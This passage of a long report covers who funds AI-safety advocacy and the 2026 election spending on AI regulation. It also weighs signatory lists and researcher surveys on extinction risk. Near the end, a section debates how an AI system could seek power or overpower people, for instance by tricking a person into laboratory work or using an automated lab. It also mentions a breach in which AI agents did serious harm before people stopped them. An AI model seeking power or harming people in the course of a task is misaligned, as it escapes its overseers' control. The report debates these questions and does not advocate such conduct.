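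In March 2026 FLI launched its $8 million "Protect What's Human" campaign, aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. About 30 million people live in those states, so FLI had roughly 27 cents to spend per person. If each viewing cost 3 cents, FLI could show everyone an advert about nine times.

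Lobbying is expensive because it takes skilled people a long time. A legislator may need several meetings, a draft amendment and answers to a rival lobbyist's objections. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $5.0 million on payroll and $4.4 million on legal and professional fees in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. Those sums cover all its work, not only lobbying. It spent another $5.8 million on marketing and communications, less than the cost of the 2026 campaign alone.

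FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from about $17 million the year before. It gave $26.7 million of this to other charities, so it is a funder as well as a campaign group.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift

FLI can afford all this because of one donor, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency then worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. That was about 50 times what FLI had received in all previous years combined.

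FLI could not turn the whole amount into cash. Selling a large amount of a cryptocurrency tends to lower its price, and the market may also fall during the sale. A charity records such a gift at its value on arrival and reports a loss if it later sells for less. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. Subtracting both from $665.8 million gives a rough estimate of about $450 million for what FLI realised. The true figure may be lower, because FLI's net assets fell in 2022 by $61 million more than its reported income and spending explain.

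The money then took an indirect route:

1. In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to other charities, according to its accounts for that year (Future of Life Institute).
2. One grant of $162.6 million set up the Lightcone Foundation, a charity that makes grants in support of FLI's sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board.
3. Lightcone has since given much of the money back. Its grants to FLI include one of $21.05 million, which Kindora, a site that compiles charity data, lists under 2026 but which closely matches FLI's income for 2024. In 2025 it gave FLI $45.2 million.

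Kindora also dates the grant that set up Lightcone to 2025. That cannot be right, since FLI's grants that year totalled $26.7 million. Lightcone's tax filing, as Siviq reproduces it, shows revenue of $163.3 million in 2022.

Some dollars therefore appear in public records three times, as Buterin's gift to FLI, as FLI's grant to Lightcone and as Lightcone's grant to FLI. Anyone who adds up the income of all the charities concerned with AI risk will count this money more than once. FLI's auditors note that one donor provided 99% of its income in 2025, but a reader has to trace the earlier grants to find that most of that donor's money originally came from Buterin.

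The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and states in *Finances* that he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". His money has made FLI less dependent on anyone else, though it will not last indefinitely. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022, enough for just over three years of spending at FLI's 2025 level.

### Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and small donors

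Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer, has much more formal power over FLI than Buterin does because he is one of its five directors. He has also donated to FLI, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. FLI refuses donations from governments and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, although Musk paid for its first research grants in 2015. It is reasonable to ask about Tallinn's investment, but it does not seem to have made FLI gentler towards Anthropic, since FLI's president, Max Tegmark, signed the MisAnthropic statement.

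Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the EA Forum, it gave FLI $1.9 million in earlier years, about 0.3% of the value of Buterin's gift. FLI also received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives away much of his money.

Coefficient Giving has been a more important funder for other parts of the movement. It has funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In 2022 it helped create the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which later paid the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Moskovitz, like Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, now works at Anthropic.

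CAIS and MIRI are US charities, so they file public tax returns that show their total income and spending, but the public copies do not have to name donors. Outsiders can identify a donor only if the charity or the donor publishes the gift, or if the donor is a foundation that must list its grants.

Ordinary supporters contribute very little to FLI's budget. It has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014, but in 2025 donors other than Lightcone gave a total of about $37,000. FLI did little fundraising that year, so it could probably raise more by asking. It would still need more than 900,000 donations of $50 to cover a year's spending at the 2025 level.

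### Money from the labs and their staff

Anthropic's staff have given $5.29 million to political committees and candidates, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which the AI policy publication Transformer compiles from Federal Election Commission records. US law lets a person give a congressional candidate up to $7,000 across the primary and general elections. Dozens of employees gave at or near that limit, but most of the money went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them.

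Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety rules. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety, gave it $400,000, plus $100,000 each to its Democratic and Republican affiliates. The tracker lists $790,000 to a committee called Dream NYC under the name of Daniel Ziegler, who signed both *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier*. These employees gave their own money, though most also have a financial interest in how the government regulates Anthropic.

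Anthropic itself has given much more. It donated $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First super PACs. Anthropic (2026) announced that both donations could be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. Many people had assumed the first donation could be used to influence elections until Transformer reported the restriction in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

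Even with this restriction, a donation can increase election spending. Tax lawyers generally advise this kind of non-profit to spend less than half its money on elections, so one with $20 million can spend almost $10 million on them. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, its total rises to $30 million and the limit to about $15 million. The non-profit can then move $5 million of other donors' money from education to elections. It is unclear whether Public First Action has done this. Its spokesman did not answer when Transformer asked how much of its money could go towards elections.

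Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and other donors had given the rest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half the money came from Anthropic, but it seems to have compared the company's July total with the non-profit's June total. With Anthropic's second gift included, the non-profit had raised over $100 million, at most 40% of it from Anthropic. The other large donors are mostly anonymous.

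### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. The first, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants one national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said such a framework would increase employment and help the US win the race against China, and that the group supported consumer protection "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers" (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)).

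Leading the Future's largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The group's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million of their total between January and March.

In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Seven months later, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* put the total at $80.8 million. Some of the difference may be money that donors promised but did not give, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors.

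Public First is the smaller network. Its founders, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run its party-focused committees. By 22 October its super PACs had spent $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, which traced only $12.9 million in donations to them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that at least $5.5 million came through Public First Action from donors whose names voters cannot look up. Transformer generally favours AI safety rules, but found it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies would hide its own donors.

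#### One very expensive primary

The Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of this was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York City who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First's Democratic committee spent about $13 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's spent about $8 million opposing him.

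Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had therefore helped defeat one supporter of regulation, only for another to win. Public First had spent more than half its money on a losing candidate. Fortune (2026) concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

It is hard to learn what voters think about AI from these races, because most of the adverts did not mention it. Public First's network supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah with an advert quoting Donald Trump's praise for her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Leading the Future's advisers also preferred to talk about jobs and immigration. In a Montana primary, a Republican who faced $877,000 of adverts from a super PAC backed by Brockman lost by 30 points. He blamed the money,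 but given the margin, he might have lost anyway.

#### After the primaries

Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after the primaries and after passing $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But it received no new donations in the next three months. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. This was apparently separate from the $25 million he and his wife had already given in September 2025.

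Both networks mostly avoided contested general election races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's spending still rose from $28.4 million in mid-October to $37.3 million by 22 November. Its network spent $5.2 million of that total supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina's Senate race.

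Newer committees joined the safety side. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million opposing candidates Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First also gave $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the safety bill SB 1047.

Voters can see an advert long before they can find out who paid for it. Building the Future, the newest affiliate of Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising in October, ahead of the 3 November election. On 1 December, Transformer's tracker listed it as having spent $2.51 million and raised nothing, because the latest available figures for its donations stopped at 30 September.

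### The largest documented sums

The table compares FLI's latest annual spending with the money behind the two election networks.

| Group | Amount | Period | Largest known donor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | $46.2 million spent | 2025 | Lightcone Foundation, $45.2 million, mostly from Buterin's 2021 gift | Future of Life Institute |
| Public First Action | Over $80 million raised | To 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, $40 million by July; most other donors not disclosed | Axios; Anthropic |
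| Public First's super PACs | $23.3 million spent | To 22 October 2026 | Public First Action, at least $5.5 million; largest named individual, Dario Amodei, $1 million | Citation Needed; Transformer |
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $37.3 million spent | To 22 November 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each | Citation Needed |
| Build American AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Citation Needed |

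Adding these amounts together would be misleading. Public First Action passes money to the Public First super PACs, so a total would count that money twice. FLI's figure also includes grants for work unrelated to lobbying.

### Do a few donors manufacture the alarm?

*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), a Politico article, described FLI as building a network to "fixate governments on the AI apocalypse". Critics of such funding think a few rich people who fear extinction have paid for research institutes, policy fellowships and campaigns, making a minority opinion look like expert consensus.

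Funding is concentrated. One gift pays for nearly everything FLI does, and FLI gives grants to other charities. Coefficient Giving has funded campaigners and, through Horizon, people who advise legislators. An official might hear the same warning from a think tank, a fellow in the office and a campaign group without realising that one foundation had funded all three.

The expert warnings came before most of the money. Many leading AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 letter when the institute had barely $200,000, before Elon Musk's donation. Some later critics of the labs, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, risked or gave up valuable shares. FLI says no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who has one vote among five directors.

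These replies make it unlikely that donors invented the alarm, but donors could still be amplifying it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about extinction and another 200 think the idea is absurd. If donors pay for 50 policy fellowships and choose only worried researchers, legislators will hear from many more worried researchers than sceptics, though the two groups are equally common. This would give legislators a distorted picture of the field even if nobody lied or changed their mind for money.

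The AI industry's spending can distort that picture too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for political groups before the 2026 elections. That is nearly four times FLI's total spending in 2025, although it includes Anthropic's donations to a group that wants stricter rules. Meta also planned to put $65 million into state elections. A legislator who discounts arguments because rich people paid to spread them would have to discount arguments from both sides.

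### Does lab money soften the demands?

The opposite suspicion is that safety groups will not ask for anything that would seriously hurt a lab that funds them. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic, along with OpenAI's executives and investors, among those buying influence. Citation Needed notes that some critics think the rules Anthropic supports would benefit its business.

The groups' demands fit this suspicion. FLI, which takes no money from AI companies, wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Public First Action, which has taken $40 million from Anthropic, works for what Anthropic calls "sensible AI safeguards". Dan Hendrycks claims that some groups did not sign the MisAnthropic statement because they feared for their funding, which, if true, would also fit the suspicion.

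Anthropic replies that it is asking for rules that would bind it too. When it announced its second donation, it wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. It wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that broke the rules, and be able to slow or block models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign against state regulation, so Anthropic was at least supporting stricter rules than some of its rivals' leaders wanted. But the more radical groups want governments to stop labs from training stronger models, and Anthropic was not asking for that.

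Donors also choose groups they already agree with. Carson and Stewart set up Public First to win elections, and a moderate proposal attracts more candidates than a ban does. They might have asked for the same laws without Anthropic's money. If so, Anthropic funded them because their demands were already moderate, and an outsider couldn't tell from the donations alone whether the money had softened those demands.

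Better evidence would be a group that dropped a demand soon after receiving a donation, or a grant agreement that specified which policies the group must support. Anthropic's published condition concerns elections, not which policies Public First Action should ask for. Tax returns and election filings list amounts, dates and some names, but they don't record conversations in which a director decides that a proposal might upset a donor. Most of Public First Action's other large donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they work for a lab or own shares in one.

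In the clearest recent case of pressure over money, staff influenced a donor. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew $25 million, about a third of what the network's super PACs had reported raising.

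## Who signs, and what signatures show about expert opinion

A list of signatories shows who was willing to support a text publicly. It does not record how many people read the text and refused to sign, so it cannot show what share of a profession agrees. It is also a poor guide to how worried each signatory is. Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed the 2015 letter on research priorities, though they hold opposite views of the danger.

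People who signed the much blunter 2023 Statement on AI Risk also differ widely on the chance of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that include 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and over 80% for Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement. The figures are second-hand, and some people meant extinction while others included a permanent loss of control. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could also have signed, since even that would be alarming.

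### Who is on the lists

Organisers have published little about their signatories' occupations or countries. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did report that about a third of the first 3,542 people to sign the Asilomar principles were AI or robotics researchers. The other two thirds' signatures are not evidence of what AI researchers think. No similar breakdown is available for the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which anyone could sign.

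The signatories' seniority varied between letters. Time pointed out in May 2023 that the most powerful people in AI companies had not signed FLI's pause letter, whereas many of the extinction statement's leading signatories held senior executive, research or policy jobs. Besides the three chief executives, they included Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, and James Manyika, a vice president at Google. The 13 signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter were much less senior. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, so the letter is much better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry.

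*Pacing the Frontier* mixes the two kinds of signatory. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, made on launch day in July 2026, the first ten people all hold leadership posts. A recruiter, an account executive and a content producer appear further down. Many people give only their employer, or the title "member of technical staff", which labs use for both engineers and researchers. The list doesn't show how many signatories do AI research or which countries they live in.

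Some people appear on several lists. Victoria Krakovna, who helped found FLI in 2014, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a Google researcher. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both that appeal and the Right to Warn letter. Adding up the totals would count these people more than once.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, writing to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. These included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, on five continents.

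Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

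They signed because they wanted to influence someone:

- Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious.
- The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, who he thought could make a difference when a thousand signatures could not.
- James Koppel, who trains software engineers, would have done a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk seriously.

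Koppel feared extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build the technology. Most of the others worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, badly paid data workers or the power of a few companies. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had accused the letter of pushing aside several of these harms. Everyone in the sample thought that AI development was moving too fast and that governments should not leave it to the free market.

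Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and those with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the paper can't be used to estimate what percentage of all signatories wanted a pause. But a few clear cases, especially Vardi's, are enough to show that a signature need not mean agreement with the main demand.

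The size of the list is also uncertain. The two students reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but FLI's counter later showed 31,810, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### What share of lab staff signed

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are the easiest to express as a percentage of staff, because every signatory claims to work for an AI company. One estimate at the time was that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed. Given the number of launch-day signatures, those percentages imply that Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees and OpenAI 11,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Meta about 74,000.

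| Staff counted | Signatories | Approximate staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 11,000 | 3% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 863 | 16,300 | 5% |
| Google, counting all of Alphabet | 191 | 183,000 | 0.1% |
| Google, supposing 5,000 people work on frontier AI | 191 | 5,000 | 4% |
| All four companies, counting everyone | 1,116 | 274,000 | 0.4% |

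Supporters could accurately say that a tenth of a leading lab had signed, and opponents that 99.6% of the four companies' employees had not. The second figure is less informative because most people at Google and Meta do not work on frontier models. Counting only frontier staff makes more sense, but that also means excluding signatories who work on other things. At least one of Meta's works on virtual reality, and one of Google's works on security for media companies that use its cloud service. The number of signatories also kept growing, and had risen by 17% by early August, when Willison reported 1,324.

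Even when counted accurately, the share of a lab's staff who sign an appeal can be lower than the share who agree with it. Some supporters may not have heard of the appeal, may dislike petitions, or may fear for their jobs. For example, if 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees sign, but only one supporter in four signed, then 400 employees agree.

The lists show signs of this fear. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter withheld their names. So did 24% of the launch-day signatories of the 2026 appeal *Pacing the Frontier*. People who were too frightened to sign even anonymously would not appear. But *Pacing the Frontier* was probably safer to sign than the Right to Warn letter, because Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. At those two labs, some junior employees may have found it more awkward to refuse a colleague than to sign.

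The opposite error is to treat signatories as typical of their colleagues, which ignores self-selection. People who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to sign something about it. In the imaginary lab, all 100 signatories want a way to slow AI down, but this doesn't show that all 1,000 employees do.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on the opinions a group reports. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers asked almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Small differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but people who choose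 to attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

### What surveys of researchers found

A survey can reduce self-selection by choosing whom to ask before knowing their views. Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not extinction, and the group paid participants. It received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

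In one version of the question, 1,321 people estimated the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the study, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the researchers combined this question with two similar ones, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

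The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds.

Campaigners sometimes simplify the result further. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher described the median view as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the researchers' estimate for extinction alone could be lower.

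#### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. If 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more, that is about 760 published researchers, or less than 4% of everyone invited. The share in the whole field could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to well over half, depending on what the others think.

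Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the respondents are unlikely to be so unusual. In 2023, only 10.3% called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. People who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Grace is defending a survey she runs, but these checks make it much less likely that activists produced the result.

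Some people refused to take the 2023 survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, who had signed the 2015 letter and won an FLI grant, declined after reading it. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. AI Impacts replies that it asked half the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction.

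Grace's figures allow a rough test of how much refusals like Dietterich's could affect the results. About 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions, or roughly 490 people, left without answering any. If all of them had answered zero, the median would fall, but about 43% of the enlarged group would still have given a probability of 5% or more. The test does not cover people who never opened the survey.

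The 2024 respondents probably include too few frontier-lab staff, because the labs now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to survey. The survey is therefore mostly evidence of what academics think, while *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence of what people at the labs think. Substantial numbers of people in both groups are worried.

#### Worry does not mean support for slowing down

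The 2024 survey also asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. People who call for a slowdown therefore share the view of about a third of these researchers.

Opinion may have changed since December 2024, which was before the Hugging Face breach and the resignations of 2026. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than nine points, so the poll is weak evidence of any change.

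Researchers also worry more about other problems than about existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Karanam wrote about this survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline gives the answer "Our survey suggests not".

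The two surveys asked about different things, and their results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a future catastrophe can still name misinformation as the main concern, because it is already happening. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so non-response is a larger problem for it than for the other survey.

### Do researchers know the odds?

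The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. An astronomer can calculate from the laws of physics whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no such theory predicts what an advanced AI system will do. That leaves personal judgement, which they think seems more precise than it is when written as a percentage. An AI researcher who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of how likely it is to end civilisation.

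In a related complaint, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning some possible evidence could prove them wrong. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction fails that test because humanity's survival would be consistent with it.

The AI Impacts surveys themselves provide good support for these critics. In the 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events are nearly the same, yet the dates are 56 years apart. In 2023, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people failing to control AI was 10%, twice the figure for the same outcome from any AI-related cause. A narrower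 outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so the researchers were inconsistent as a group, though no individual need have been.

Grace's best defence of her sample is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, so activists did not inflate the result. But this also suggests that thinking about the question made little difference to the answer, as one would expect if the answers were guesses.

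Individual signatories' estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Evan Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, while Geoffrey Irving gave no time limit for his. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

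Many people who warn about AI accept much of this criticism. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Grace does not think the survey forecasts are highly reliable. She defends asking for them because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and the surveys proved that claim wrong. She adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, because deciding not to regulate a technology also relies on a guess about how dangerous it is.

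The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. This can show who is good at predicting the next few years of AI progress, but not who is right about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. But their argument applies just as much to confident reassurance, because nobody has the evidence to justify an estimate of 0.01% either.

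### Could an AI system overpower people?

LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will learn to build limits into AI systems as they learned to make jet engines safe.

Those who fear a takeover reply that a system that doesn't want power for its own sake might still seek it, because power helps with almost any goal, including one its developers gave it by accident. They also object to the comparison with jet engines, because engineers learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people, and nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that a system can do serious harm without a human-like desire to dominate. But people noticed and stopped the agents, so the breach does not show that an AI system could defeat a society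 trying to resist it.

The practical steps are also in dispute. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily create a virus capable of wiping out humanity. He told Scripps News that the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right, and that the whole process fails if any part is wrong. If design alone were enough, he said, developing drugs would be very easy.

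Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks it might use an automated laboratory without human help. Both answers address who would do the experiments, but Xing's main point is that experiments often fail. The disagreement depends on how far greater intelligence can replace trial and error, which nobody has tested with a system much smarter than people.

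### Is the alarm marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. They also suspect that when a lab's executives and staff sign a warning, they are advertising the lab.

Jacob Coxon expected this response when he resigned from Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote. International Business Times reported him as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the executives were playing down their fears in public, and a company using fear to advertise would do the opposite. Outsiders have only his word for the private conversations.

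Readers can more easily check what people gave up or risked. Coxon forfeited shares, Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity, and most of the lab employees who supported California's SB 1047 were contradicting their employers. Most of the academics who answered the AI Impacts surveys had no frontier model to sell, but many of them were also worried.

Executives' signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than four months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and there is no sign that signing harmed him or the company. He had expressed the same fears before Anthropic existed, so he probably means them. But his signature alone doesn't show that, because he could have signed only to help the company.

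## How the statements compare, and what followed

The table compares twelve of the main statements from January 2015 to November 2026. It uses the latest known number of signatories for each, which for *Pacing the Frontier* comes from CNN in September. The share of signatories from frontier labs is often unknown because few organisers published a breakdown by employer.

| Statement | Organiser | Addressed to | Demand | Signatories | From frontier labs | Met? |
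|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | FLI | AI researchers | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251; researchers, then the public | Unknown | Yes, on a small scale |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | FLI | Researchers and companies | Follow 23 principles | 5,720; about a third AI or robotics researchers at an early count | Unknown | Nobody checks |
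| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | AI labs, then governments | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | 31,810; open to anyone | Unknown | No |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | CAIS | No one in particular | Make extinction risk a global priority | Over 350 at first; researchers and executives | Unknown; three chief executives signed | Too general to judge |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | IDAIS | Governments and developers | Forbid five AI behaviours | A short list of Chinese and Western scientists | Unknown | No |
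| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Lab staff | AI companies | Let staff criticise and report risks | 13 | All, current or former | Partly |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | Lab staff | California's governor | Sign the bill | Over 100 | All, current or former | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | CeSIA and two partners | Governments | Agree enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Unknown; some senior staff | Not by 10 November 2026 |
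| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | No one in particular | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 at the highest count; open to anyone | Unknown | No, though a US bill proposes it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | FLI and allies | No one in particular | 34 principles | 42 organisations, plus individuals | Unknown | Too broad to judge as a whole |
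| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Lab staff, with Encode AI | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing | Nearly 1,400 | Nearly all | Barely begun |
| MisAnthropic statement, November 2026 | CAIS | The public | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Over 1,000; academics, campaigners, technologists | Unknown; some former staff | No visible effect |

The 2015 letter was the most successful and the easiest to satisfy. Elon Musk and other donors funded some of the research its signatories wanted, and no company had to give anything up. Most of the later demands required a lab or a government to accept a limit on what it could do.

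### From research to pacing

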